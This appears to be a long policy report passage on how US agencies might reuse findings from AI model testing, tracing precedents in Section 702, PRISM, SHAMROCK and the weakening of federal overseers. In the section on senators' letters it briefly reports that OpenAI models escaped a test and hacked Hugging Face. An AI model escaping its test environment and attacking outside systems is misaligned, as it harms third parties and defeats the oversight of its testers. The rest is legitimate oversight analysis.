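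This uncertainty also affects companies' dealings with each other. When Frontier Model Forum members exchange jailbreaks, the Act's antitrust exemption applies only if those jailbreaks qualify. Daniel thinks the current definitions could cover much of what defenders need for AI, but wants Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers.

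Whether the Act's use limits apply also depends on who made the finding. They would not apply to the CAISI tester's 14 router files, because she works for the government and so nobody "provided" the files to it. They would apply if the developer's engineers had found the same flaws and reported them through DHS. The Act therefore gives the least protection to findings from government testing, though developers have the most reason to worry about them.

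### What a law for AI findings would have to add

Congress has already reused the closed list. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* applies a similar one to reports of cyber incidents under a 2022 law, which makes reporting compulsory for some companies. A version for AI findings would need several changes:

- Definitions that include jailbreaks, elicitation methods and capability results, whether the danger is hacking or a chemical weapon.
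- Coverage of anything government testers learn from a model that a developer supplied.
- An explicit rule on intrusions, with any exception for stopping an attack in progress written out.
- A rule for flaws that an agency finds by using a shared method.
- Forwarding by need. Automatic sharing is useful for a malicious web address, but would send a jailbreak to every agency on the list.
- Protection from lawsuits for developers who share with CAISI directly.
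- Access logs, and inspectors with the authority to compare them with operational records.

The rule on intrusions could weaken defence. Suppose the NSA already uses a router flaw that a developer then reports. If the report barred the agency from using the flaw again, the agency would lose a source of intelligence. Its managers might therefore keep operational staff from reading such reports, which would harm defenders in the same way as a staff barrier. A sealed, dated list of flaws the agency already knew would make it possible to exempt those flaws from the rule.

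A detailed statute could also become outdated quickly. Congress has failed for more than a year to agree on a long-term renewal of the 2015 act, even though the act has support in both parties, so it might not correct a poor definition of "jailbreak" for years. Lawmakers could put the purpose limit in the statute and let an agency update the list of covered findings, though Daniel warns that courts now defer less to agencies' interpretations of the law.

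None of the renewal bills that Roll Call describes contains such a scheme. One of Senator Gary Peters's two bills would simply extend the Act to 2035, and the other would add retroactive protection and a new name. Representative Andrew Garbarino's House bill would also extend the Act to 2035, with some changes. An earlier proposal, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have adapted federal vulnerability databases to AI and created a separate database for AI safety incidents. It mainly concerned collecting and sharing reports, and Congress did not pass it.

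## Section 702, PRISM and company transparency reports

Section 702 of FISA is supervised much more closely than the 2015 Act, whose inspectors rely mostly on interviews and a few examples. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 so that agencies could collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each person. A court reviews the programme every year, Justice Department lawyers audit searches of the data, and agencies must report their own violations. Agencies still broke its purpose limit for years, even though it is probably the most closely supervised such limit in American intelligence.

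### How the programme works

1. **Certification.** Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence tell the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court what kinds of intelligence they want and what rules their staff will follow. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, lists four current subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and the drug trade.
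2. **Court approval.** A judge checks the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and can approve them for up to a year. The judge does not approve individual targets.
3. **Targeting.** Analysts choose foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad. There were 291,824 targets in 2024, up from 89,138 in 2013. Analysts may not pick a foreigner as a way of reading a particular American's messages, which is called reverse targeting.
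4. **Compelled help.** Under PRISM, the government gives a company such as Google an email address, and the company must hand over messages to and from it. In "upstream" collection, network operators help the NSA scan traffic on the internet's main cables.
5. **Minimisation.** Agencies must limit what they keep and share about Americans. They can generally keep unreviewed data for five years after the certification expires, and the NSA can share most raw PRISM data with the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center.
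6. **Searches.** Staff can search the stored data for a named American if they have good reason to expect foreign intelligence. The FBI could also search purely for evidence of a crime until 2024, when Congress banned this with narrow exceptions, such as threats to life.

These searches allow secondary use. For example, the NSA collects an American's email because a foreign target received it, and an FBI agent later searches the collected data for that American. Officials have argued that agencies may use lawfully acquired information for any legitimate government purpose. Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center who wants Congress to rewrite the law, replies that this would make minimisation meaningless. The NSA could make the same argument about a router flaw it lawfully received from an AI test.

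The programme is also valuable. The government attributes more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing to it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Goitein accepts that agencies have used it to uncover terrorist plots and investigate foreign hackers.

### How well the limits held

In 2011 the government told the court that upstream collection was picking up messages the judges had never knowingly approved. NSA equipment could not always separate one email from a bundle, such as a view of a whole inbox. Judge John Bates estimated that the agency was collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year, out of more than 250 million communications collected under Section 702 as a whole. He wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. He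 found that the rules for handling the bundles violated the Fourth Amendment. The NSA responded by setting the riskiest bundles apart and keeping upstream data for a shorter time.

The NSA was also collecting messages "about" a target, which were neither to nor from the target but contained, for example, the target's email address. Because this collected so many Americans' messages, the court had barred analysts from searching upstream data for information about Americans. In late 2016 the NSA admitted that analysts had broken this rule far more often than it had disclosed. After years of failing to control the searches, the NSA found it easier to end "about" collection, which it did in April 2017. Congress banned the practice in 2024.

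The FBI broke the rules on a larger scale. A court opinion released in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches of FISA data, mostly in 2020 and early 2021. In each case, FBI staff had no adequate reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The figure counts searches, not people, so a single batch can add thousands, as when an analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

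The FBI's yearly totals count all searches for Americans, both proper and improper. The government also switched from counting searches to counting unique search terms, such as names or email addresses, which comes closer to the number of people searched for.

| Year to November | Searches | Different search terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | About 2.9 million |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
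| 2023 | No longer the reported figure | 57,094 |
| 2024 | No longer the reported figure | 5,518, incomplete |
| 2025 | No longer the reported figure | 7,413, incomplete |

Much of the fall came from changing a default. Until the reforms of 2021 and 2022, an agent's ordinary search covered Section 702 data unless the agent opted out. Afterwards, agents had to opt in, and The Hill reported that they also needed a lawyer's approval for batches of more than 100 searches. The 2021 total was unusually high because about 1.9 million search terms related to possible victims of foreign hackers attacking critical infrastructure. Even without those, the total fell by more than 80% in a year. An agency that stores AI test findings could likewise exclude them from general searches unless a user asks for them and gives a reason.

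The hacking searches also show why agencies want broad access. An FBI agent looking for a hospital's name in a foreign hacker's messages may be trying to warn the hospital. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) examined how the FBI had changed its searches. Some employees told the reviewers about "audit fatigue", and Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* quotes their concern that colleagues had stopped searching the data. The pre-2002 wall had a similar effect on agents who feared punishment for sharing information.

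#### Searches that nobody counted

The FBI now almost always follows the rules, according to official figures. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for the searches that the FBI identified and Justice Department lawyers reviewed. If that rate held for all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 80 would have been improper.

However, the FBI did not identify all of them. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of an "advanced filter function" in an FBI system. An agent who had opened a foreign target's messages could use it to pick a name from a list of the target's contacts and read that person's messages. The FBI treated this as filtering rather than searching, so it did not count these searches, and its agents probably did not record their reasons or get the required approvals. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025 but could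 not reconstruct how agents had used it.

Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reported that the Justice Department's inspector general found fewer violations than before but could not conclude that they were "entirely in the past". In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to similar tools. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which relies on press accounts of the classified ruling, reports that the NSA and CIA also used them. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing The New York Times, reported that the Justice Department was appealing.

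An AI testing agreement could fail in the same way. Suppose CAISI logs everyone who opens the 14 router files. If an agency's AI assistant can read the same folder, an analyst could ask it which routers have weak login checks and get the answer without opening a file. An agreement should therefore require a log entry whenever information from a finding reaches a person, whatever the software calls the operation.

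### The oversight board and the 2024 law

In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, concluded that Section 702 was valuable but that searching the collected data for Americans' communications posed serious risks to privacy. Three of its five members wanted a judge to approve such searches before staff read the results, but the other two disagreed. The board also found that the FBI ran searches before it had any factual basis to suspect a crime or a threat, and that the NSA rarely deleted Americans' messages before the retention period ended. The board lost its quorum in January 2025.

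In April 2024 the House came one vote short of adding a warrant requirement. Congress instead passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which wrote many of the FBI's internal reforms into law, including requirements to record the reasons for searches and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. Congress had passed a narrower warrant rule for some criminal investigations in 2018, and Goitein says the FBI never complied with it in six years. A federal trial court in New York has since held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for certain searches, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains.

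The 2024 law also widened the definition of companies that must help, from phone companies, email services and similar providers to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Congress reportedly made this change because a data centre operator had persuaded the surveillance court that it was not covered. The law exempts a few kinds of business, such as hotels and restaurants. A developer that stores users' conversations with a chatbot was probably covered already, but the new definition also covers the data centre that hosts those conversations. Section 702 applies to foreign targets' communications, so the government could use it to get a target's chatbot conversations but not a developer's jailbreaks or model weights, though it might be able to get those under other compulsory powers.

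### The lapse in June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. The Trump administration wanted an 18-month renewal without changes, but members of both parties objected, and Congress passed an extension to April 30, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. On April 30, the House voted 261 to 111 for a second extension, to June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily, Democratic support for renewal collapsed, and the law lapsed.

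The surveillance continued because orders and directives already in force remain valid until they expire. The court had approved the programme on March 17, so agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply and keep their protection from lawsuits, and that the court still supervises the programme. Once the approval expires, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target under FISA's original rules.

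Renewal was still unresolved in late November. The senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Representative Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted to renew the law before the new Congress meets (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senator Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. In June, two Republican committee chairs had suggested that the administration draft an executive order to cover any gap. Surveillance under such an order might escape the court's yearly review, because the statute gives the court its supervisory role.

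### How the violations came to light

The public knows about the improper searches because several people had to record and report them. The FBI's systems recorded who searched for what. Justice Department lawyers checked the searches and asked agents to justify them. The court's rules required the government to report violations, and judges described them in opinions. Since 2015, the law has required officials to review significant opinions for release.

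The government is slow to release these opinions. Bates's 2011 opinion became public in August 2013, after the Snowden leaks forced the subject into the open. The opinion with the 278,000 figure took 13 months to be released. The March 2025 opinion on the FBI's filter tool took about six months, according to ODNI (2026).

The government had until September 13, 2026 to release the March 2026 FISA Court ruling. It missed that deadline, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff then demanded an explanation by November 6, according to the VPNLab.io editorial team (2026) in *Senators*. The American Prospect (2026) notes that the public learned of the ruling only because The New York Times reported on it in April.

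Agencies need the court's approval every year, so they have a strong reason to report problems before a judge finds out some other way. A developer could create a similar incentive with a testing agreement that ends an agency's access after a year unless the agency reports its violations and provides logs that an inspector has checked. The developer would have the most influence shortly before it released a new model.

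Even so, this kind of supervision depends on records. When Justice Department lawyers discovered the filter tool, they knew that people had run unlogged searches but could not count them or check why they were run. Those lawyers were at least examining software in a known system, whereas an NSA analyst who remembers the hypothetical tester's prompt can type it into a different model that the agency runs itself. Auditors would find nothing wrong in CAISI's files and would not know where to look unless they also had the logs of the NSA's model. Inspectors should therefore be able to see how an agency uses its models as well as who reads the test reports.

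### What the companies did after June 2013

On June 6, 2013, The Guardian and The Washington Post published leaked slides about PRISM. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Yahoo and Apple. The companies denied giving the government direct access to their servers, and several said they had never heard of PRISM. These denials appear to have been accurate but incomplete. PRISM was the government's internal name for the program, and the companies were handing over messages under secret directives they could not discuss.

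In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with a directive under the temporary law that preceded Section 702. The surveillance court ordered it to comply in April 2008, ruling that the directive was still enforceable although the temporary law had expired. The Congressional Research Service cites that ruling in explaining the 2026 lapse. Yahoo appealed and kept refusing to comply until the government asked in May for a fine of $250,000 a day. It lost the appeal in August and could not tell its customers about the case for five years.

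The PRISM slides made the companies look like willing partners, and the companies wanted to publish numbers to show how few customers were affected. Google and Microsoft asked the surveillance court for permission in June 2013, and Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn later joined them. In January 2014 the companies dropped their cases in return for permission to publish the numbers in bands. They could report each kind of national security demand in bands of 1,000, or combine all kinds and use bands of 250.

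The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 put a similar system into law and added bands of 500 and 100. In general, a company that wants to report in narrower bands has to combine more kinds of demand into a single figure. Under the more detailed options, the company leaves the first order for a new product out of its figures for about a year and a half, so that targets do not learn that the government can now collect data from it.

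Twitter sued in October 2014, arguing that the First Amendment protected its right to publish exact numbers, including zero. A trial judge ruled for the government in 2020 after reading classified evidence about the harm that exact figures might cause. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that ruling in March 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

#### MUSCULAR and encryption

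In October 2013 The Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were also copying data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, under a programme called MUSCULAR. According to a leaked document, it produced about 181 million new records in 30 days, ranging from details of who emailed whom to the contents of messages. The companies had not agreed to this and apparently did not know about it. Because the collection took place overseas, Section 702 and its court's oversight did not apply.

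Google had already begun encrypting its internal links and sped up the work. Yahoo said it had finished encrypting traffic between its data centres by the end of March 2014, and Microsoft announced similar plans. Encryption made bulk copying from the cables much less useful, whatever legal authority an agency claimed. It did not affect PRISM, because the government can still order a company to hand over any customer messages the company can read.

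An AI developer also needs both legal and technical protection. A use clause governs the prompt the developer gives CAISI, but not a copy that a foreign or allied spy agency takes from a poorly protected server overseas. The developer can reduce that risk by encrypting its test records and keeping few copies.

### What transparency reports reveal and hide

The bands hide small numbers much better than large ones. A company that reports 0–499 orders may have received anywhere from none to 499. One that reports 20,000–20,499 affected accounts has given the true figure to within about 2.5%. Readers can therefore follow trends at the largest companies, while a small company's reports may look the same for years.

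The number of orders is also a poor measure of the amount of surveillance, because one Section 702 directive can cover thousands of accounts. The number of accounts is a better measure, but it does not show how many Americans were in contact with the targets, and the government has refused to estimate that figure for the programme as a whole.

MUSCULAR would not have appeared in any company's report, because a company can count only the demands it receives. A company also doesn't know what an agency does with the messages afterwards. Even if Google had published the exact number of its directives in 2021, readers would not have learned that an FBI analyst had searched for 19,000 campaign donors. That information came from government logs and the court.

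### A report on government access to AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic follow the older companies' practice of publishing periodic counts of government requests for user data, which cover customers' accounts and conversations. They also describe some government tests in blog posts and in documents that accompany new models. No major developer appears to publish a regular report on all the models, methods and flaws it shares with governments.

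Such a report would face different legal limits, because the reporting bands in the USA FREEDOM Act apply to compulsory national security demands and testing is voluntary. A developer could give exact numbers unless it had signed a confidentiality clause or the information was classified. It should settle what it may publish before signing a testing agreement. For the invented router test, a report might contain the following.

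| Subject | Sample entry | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "CAISI used one unreleased model without safeguards for 30 days." | The developer |
| People | "Staff from two other agencies took part." | The developer, if the agencies identify their staff |
| Material supplied | "One safeguard design and four jailbreaks. No weights." | The developer |
| Flaws | "Testers found 14 flaws in other companies' products. Nine have repairs." | CAISI, which would have to tell the developer |
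| Onward sharing | "CAISI sent the flaws to CISA and the prompt to nobody." | CAISI |
| Terms | The use clause, without individuals' names | Both |
| Other government use | "One defence agency uses the model under a separate contract." | The developer, though the contract may be secret |
| Disputes | "The developer refused one request to extend access." | The developer |

Entries about access and material would be the most reliable, because the developer can check them against its own records. Outsiders could also learn from them whether companies really remove safeguards for testers or have begun to hold back, which they cannot tell now. The entries on flaws and onward sharing would be blank without CAISI's cooperation. A statement such as "we know of no offensive use" would be weak evidence, since the developer has no reliable way to find out.

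Security officials would have reasonable objections to some of this. A foreign intelligence service could learn which model a defence agency relies on and try to steal or corrupt it. Criminals would learn from a count of unrepaired flaws that a search with a similar model might succeed. Publishing after a six-month delay and leaving out unrepaired flaws would reduce both risks, and the entry about other government use could omit agency names.

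Competition is a harder problem, because an agency might prefer to work with a developer that publishes nothing, and developers that want government contracts know this. The five companies with CAISI agreements could avoid competing to disclose less by adopting the same reporting format. There is a similar precedent from 2013, when five technology companies asked the surveillance court for the same permission.

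## Inspectors general, Congress and public reporting

A developer that suspects an operational unit of using its findings cannot search the unit's files. That takes someone with a security clearance and legal authority, which in the United States could be an inspector general, a congressional intelligence committee or the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. But no public law or order appears to require any of them to check what agencies do with AI test findings.

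### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from inside it, and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The president appoints the inspectors general of the NSA, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department, and the Senate confirms them. Only the president can remove them, and to do so he must give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", under a 2022 amendment that Law & Crime quotes.

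Inspectors general have a legal right to their own agency's records and can subpoena documents from companies. The defense secretary may cite national security to stop the department's inspector general from examining intelligence matters or operational plans, but must then tell Congress. Inspectors general send their reports to the agency's head and to congressional committees, and the NSA's inspector general also publishes unclassified summaries.

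In the invented router test, the Commerce inspector general could find out who at CAISI opened the 14 files and where CAISI sent them. The NSA inspector general could find out which flaws the agency's operators use. They would have to compare their records to detect secondary use. Inspectors general from seven agencies already work together on the reviews that the 2015 information-sharing law requires, so a joint audit is practical, but nobody is required to order one for AI findings.

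An employee who sees misuse can also report it. Intelligence staff may take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The term covers serious abuses and violations of law, so breaking a promise made in a non-binding memorandum might not qualify. A developer that wants NSA staff to report breaches should therefore ask the agency to turn its promise into an internal rule.

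### The intelligence committees

The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. Leaders in each chamber choose the members, so the president cannot dismiss them. By law, the agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees can subpoena records and influence budgets. The Senate committee also questions nominees, including Joshua Rudd, now the NSA's director (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2026).

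Members of the congressional intelligence committees depend heavily on what agencies tell them, because a few dozen staff cannot follow every operation. They hold most of their discussions in secret and usually could not tell a developer what they had learned. However, the 1976 resolution that created the Senate committee lets the full Senate publish classified information over the president's objection.

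As a finding moves between agencies, the committees overseeing it also change. CAISI answers to the committees for commerce and science, the NSA mainly to the intelligence committees, and Cyber Command to the armed services committees. The defense secretary must notify the armed services committees of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. The secretary might report that Cyber Command had entered a network but not that the flaw it used came from an AI test.

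### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, according to the board. No more than three may come from one party, and without three members the board cannot start new oversight projects, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). The board has a right to agencies' records and publishes unclassified versions of its reports where it can.

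The main obstacle to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewing AI findings is its remit. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the board's task as analysing and reporting on counterterrorism. The board might examine the use of AI to search Americans' messages for terrorists, but it would have little reason to examine a break-in at a foreign ministry.

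### Thirty years of telegrams

Overseers have uncovered serious secondary use before, but slowly. During the Second World War, the US Army read international telegrams under wartime censorship. In August 1945 it asked RCA, ITT and Western Union to keep supplying the telegrams in peacetime. The companies agreed, although they worried that it was illegal. The arrangement became Project SHAMROCK, which the NSA later took over.

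In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured company executives that the government would protect them from prosecution and public embarrassment. He said that he spoke for President Truman and that the attorney general agreed, but that he could not bind their successors. The next defense secretary repeated the assurance in 1949, and the companies seem not to have asked again. The main assurances concerned the companies' legal risk and did little to limit what the government could do with the telegrams.

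At first the government wanted foreign governments' messages. In the 1960s companies began supplying telegrams on magnetic tape, which the NSA could search by computer. Other agencies gave the NSA names to search for, including those of American civil rights and antiwar activists. In the programme's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

In 1975 the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, found a reference in CIA papers to a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams. Louis Tordella, a retired NSA deputy director, then explained the programme, called SHAMROCK, to one of the committee's investigators. The defense secretary had ended SHAMROCK that May, during the inquiry, and Senator Frank Church made the findings public in November over the Ford administration's objections. The scandal led to the permanent congressional intelligence committees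 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

SHAMROCK moved so many telegrams that somebody had to collect tapes, rent an office and keep records. An analyst who remembers the tester's prompt needs none of that, so investigators would have fewer clues and would probably depend even more on a person like Tordella who was willing to talk.

### The CIA's search of Senate computers

A barrier between the CIA and the Senate failed in 2014, and an inspector general established the facts within months. The Senate intelligence committee was investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners. The CIA had insisted that the committee's investigators read the agency's records on CIA computers in Virginia. The two sides had agreed to wall off part of the network for the investigators, and CIA computer staff would enter that part only for maintenance.

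In January 2014 CIA employees searched that space because they suspected that the investigators had obtained an internal review the agency had not meant to give them. The committee's leaders learned of the search from the CIA's director, John Brennan, when he complained to them about the investigators. When the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, publicly accused the agency that March, Brennan dismissed the charge.

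The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, reported in July that five employees had improperly entered the space or caused others to do so. Two were lawyers and three were computer staff. The computer staff had also shown "a lack of candor" with his investigators. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone, and a panel that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment, partly because the CIA and the committee had never shared a clear understanding of the rules.

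Buckley knew which computers and which week to examine, and the employees had left traces on a network that his agency ran. An auditor of AI findings might lack these advantages. The panel's conclusion shows the risk of vague drafting, which made it easier to excuse a breach that the inspector general had already confirmed.

### What has happened to the overseers since January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without the notice or reasons that the law requires. One was Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office could investigate the NSA and Cyber Command. Storch and seven others sued. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but refused to reinstate the plaintiffs because they had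 not shown irreparable harm. She also reasoned that Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the case as ongoing.

The offices kept their staff and legal powers, so they can continue audits. But an inspector general who starts an unwelcome audit of the NSA's AI work now knows that the president can fire them in violation of the notice rule and not have to reinstate them.

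In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that Judge Reggie Walton declared their dismissals void that May. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his ruling while the government appealed. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the court then put the appeal on hold pending a Supreme Court case about another agency.

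The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026, holding six to three that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the reasoning probably extends to other commissions that issue binding rules, judge disputes or sue companies. The oversight board only advises and reports, so LeBlanc and Felten can argue that *Slaughter* does not settle their case. They also have to show that Congress protected them from dismissal, since the board's statute does not address removal.

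The dispute was still open in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the board's former members. On November 17, a D.C. Circuit panel considered what *Slaughter* means for removals at two little-known boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

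In April 2026 the board's staff published a report that largely praised Section 702, shortly before the law was due to expire. Civil liberties groups questioned whether findings from a one-member board were valid, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The report may be right about the programme's value, which the full board also accepted in 2023, but a developer would have similar doubts if a one-member board cleared the NSA of misusing an AI finding.

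The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* with quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting when too few members remain. Such rules may restrain a president who wants to use a regulator's powers, but they can also help a president disable a watchdog. Trump stopped the oversight board from opening new projects by dismissing three members. Congress could instead let a watchdog's remaining members and staff open reviews without a quorum, though their reports would carry less authority.

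### The halt to CAISI's reports

Public reports can continue after an overseer is removed, but only if officials allow the evaluator to publish. On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. It came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

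CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. This is bad for a developer worried about secondary use, because the NSA could still receive the findings while the public could no longer see them.

Some reports have appeared since, including a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI published in July. Yet ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The halt may apply mainly to American models, or officials may approve exceptions one at a time. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

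There are good security reasons to withhold some reports. Foreign spies could use a report on an unreleased model to choose which company to steal from, and detailed scores to learn which attacks American testers know how to check for. Criminals may act on a warning before hospitals can update their routers. An official who has seen only the classified results may also be right that several harmless-looking numbers would together reveal something important.

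Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt in his June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) pointed out that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had exposed security weaknesses that American businesses could then avoid. He asked for publication "to the extent possible", which leaves officials room to withhold attack methods and unpatched flaws.

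Most of the security concerns justify delaying publication or omitting details, but few justify silence about a model that the public can already use. A government can publish more, as Britain has done. UK AISI does not publish everything it finds, but in April 2026 it published an evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking ability while Anthropic was still restricting access to the model. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined results from many models and showed how fast abilities were growing without ranking each company's product.

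Neither country's reports normally list the agencies that received the findings, so readers can learn how well a model hacks but not whether GCHQ or the NSA has the prompts used to test it. Adding a line that names the recipients would give a committee a starting point for its inquiries. An evaluator could put that line in a classified annex if the names were sensitive.

### The senators' letters and the new Congress

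Several other groups of lawmakers wrote to the administration about AI in 2026. In May a bipartisan group urged the White House, in a letter obtained by Axios, to respond to models that find software flaws faster than anyone can repair them. In June Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who supported the executive order, asked that voluntary testing also cover AI that can improve itself without human help, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

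In August, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner wrote a letter criticizing the administration's handling of AI models (Office of Senator Gillibrand). CyberScoop reported that they complained the administration had been too passive when OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, and had overstepped when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. The senators called for a public testing framework in law and requested an unclassified explanation of current policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate, 2026).

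That format would suit questions about secondary use. Officials could say in public whether a rule restricts operational units, and name the units in the annex. But the senators' main demands concern how the government tests models and restricts their release, and Budd's letter includes no question about what the NSA does with the results. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that advocates on the left and right have asked the White House to release its testing framework. The framework might at least show whether such a rule exists.

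Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, but no public plan appears to include an audit of how agencies use test findings. A Democratic majority might not want strict limits. Representative Himes, who could become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, has argued that spy agencies need early access to the models, though as chairman he would have the power to ask what they do with it.

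### What each overseer could see in the router case

Suppose an NSA operational unit uses one of the 14 router flaws to enter a foreign ministry's network. Separately, an analyst who remembers the tester's prompt types a version of it into the NSA's own copy of a model and finds a new flaw.

| Overseer | What it could see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce inspector general | Who opened the 14 files at CAISI, and where CAISI sent them | Everything the NSA did afterwards |
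| NSA inspector general | The flaw the unit used, and the analyst's prompts if the agency logged them | CAISI's internal records, unless Commerce shares them |
| Intelligence committees | Both agencies' records, if they know what to request | An operation that officials describe without saying where the flaw came from |
| Oversight board | Little, unless the case involves terrorism and privacy | Both uses, and without a quorum it could not open a project |
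| Readers of CAISI's reports | "14 of 20 routers", if CAISI may publish it | Both uses |

The NSA's inspector general is in the best position to detect the first use of any of the 14 flaws, provided she has the list. If she checked a random tenth of operations without it, she would have only about a 10% chance of examining the operation that used one. The list would let her search the records of every operation for those flaws.

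The agency's dated records might show that it already knew of the flaw, so a match would not prove misuse. But if its first record of the flaw came five weeks after a member of the unit opened CAISI's file, the agency would need to explain how it learned of the flaw.

Security officials could object that such an audit puts the country's hacking tools and a list of unrepaired flaws in one place. The inspector general's staff could reduce that risk by doing the comparison inside the NSA and telling Congress only how many matches they could not explain. Operational staff might also avoid CAISI's warnings for fear that the log entry would look suspicious, so the rules should say explicitly that reading them is not an offence.

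The second use is much harder to detect because the new flaw isn't on any list. The inspector general could search the model's logs for wording similar to the tester's prompt, but a resemblance would be weak evidence.

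## Legal powers that override voluntary limits

Overseers can check whether an agency has kept a promise about how it will use shared material, but the government can get around that promise without breaking it. It can order the developer to hand over the same material, punish it for refusing, or change the law. Suppose CAISI agrees that only its testers may read the invented prompt for finding router flaws. Another department could demand a copy from the developer under a statute, and CAISI's terms would not cover that copy.

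| Power | What it can reach | Main limits | Known use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Company records, including test results, and priority for government orders | Must serve national defence, and Congress has to keep renewing it | Biden's order on safety test results in 2023, and a threat against Anthropic in 2026 |
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Transfers of technology to foreigners, including a company's own foreign staff | Generally exempts published information, and its reach over hosted models is disputed | Two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
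| Supply-chain risk laws (10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713) | A company's place in government systems and contracts | Give the government no right to information or models | Anthropic in March 2026 |
| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Publication of an invention described in a patent application | Does not reach methods that nobody tries to patent | No public case involving a leading AI model |
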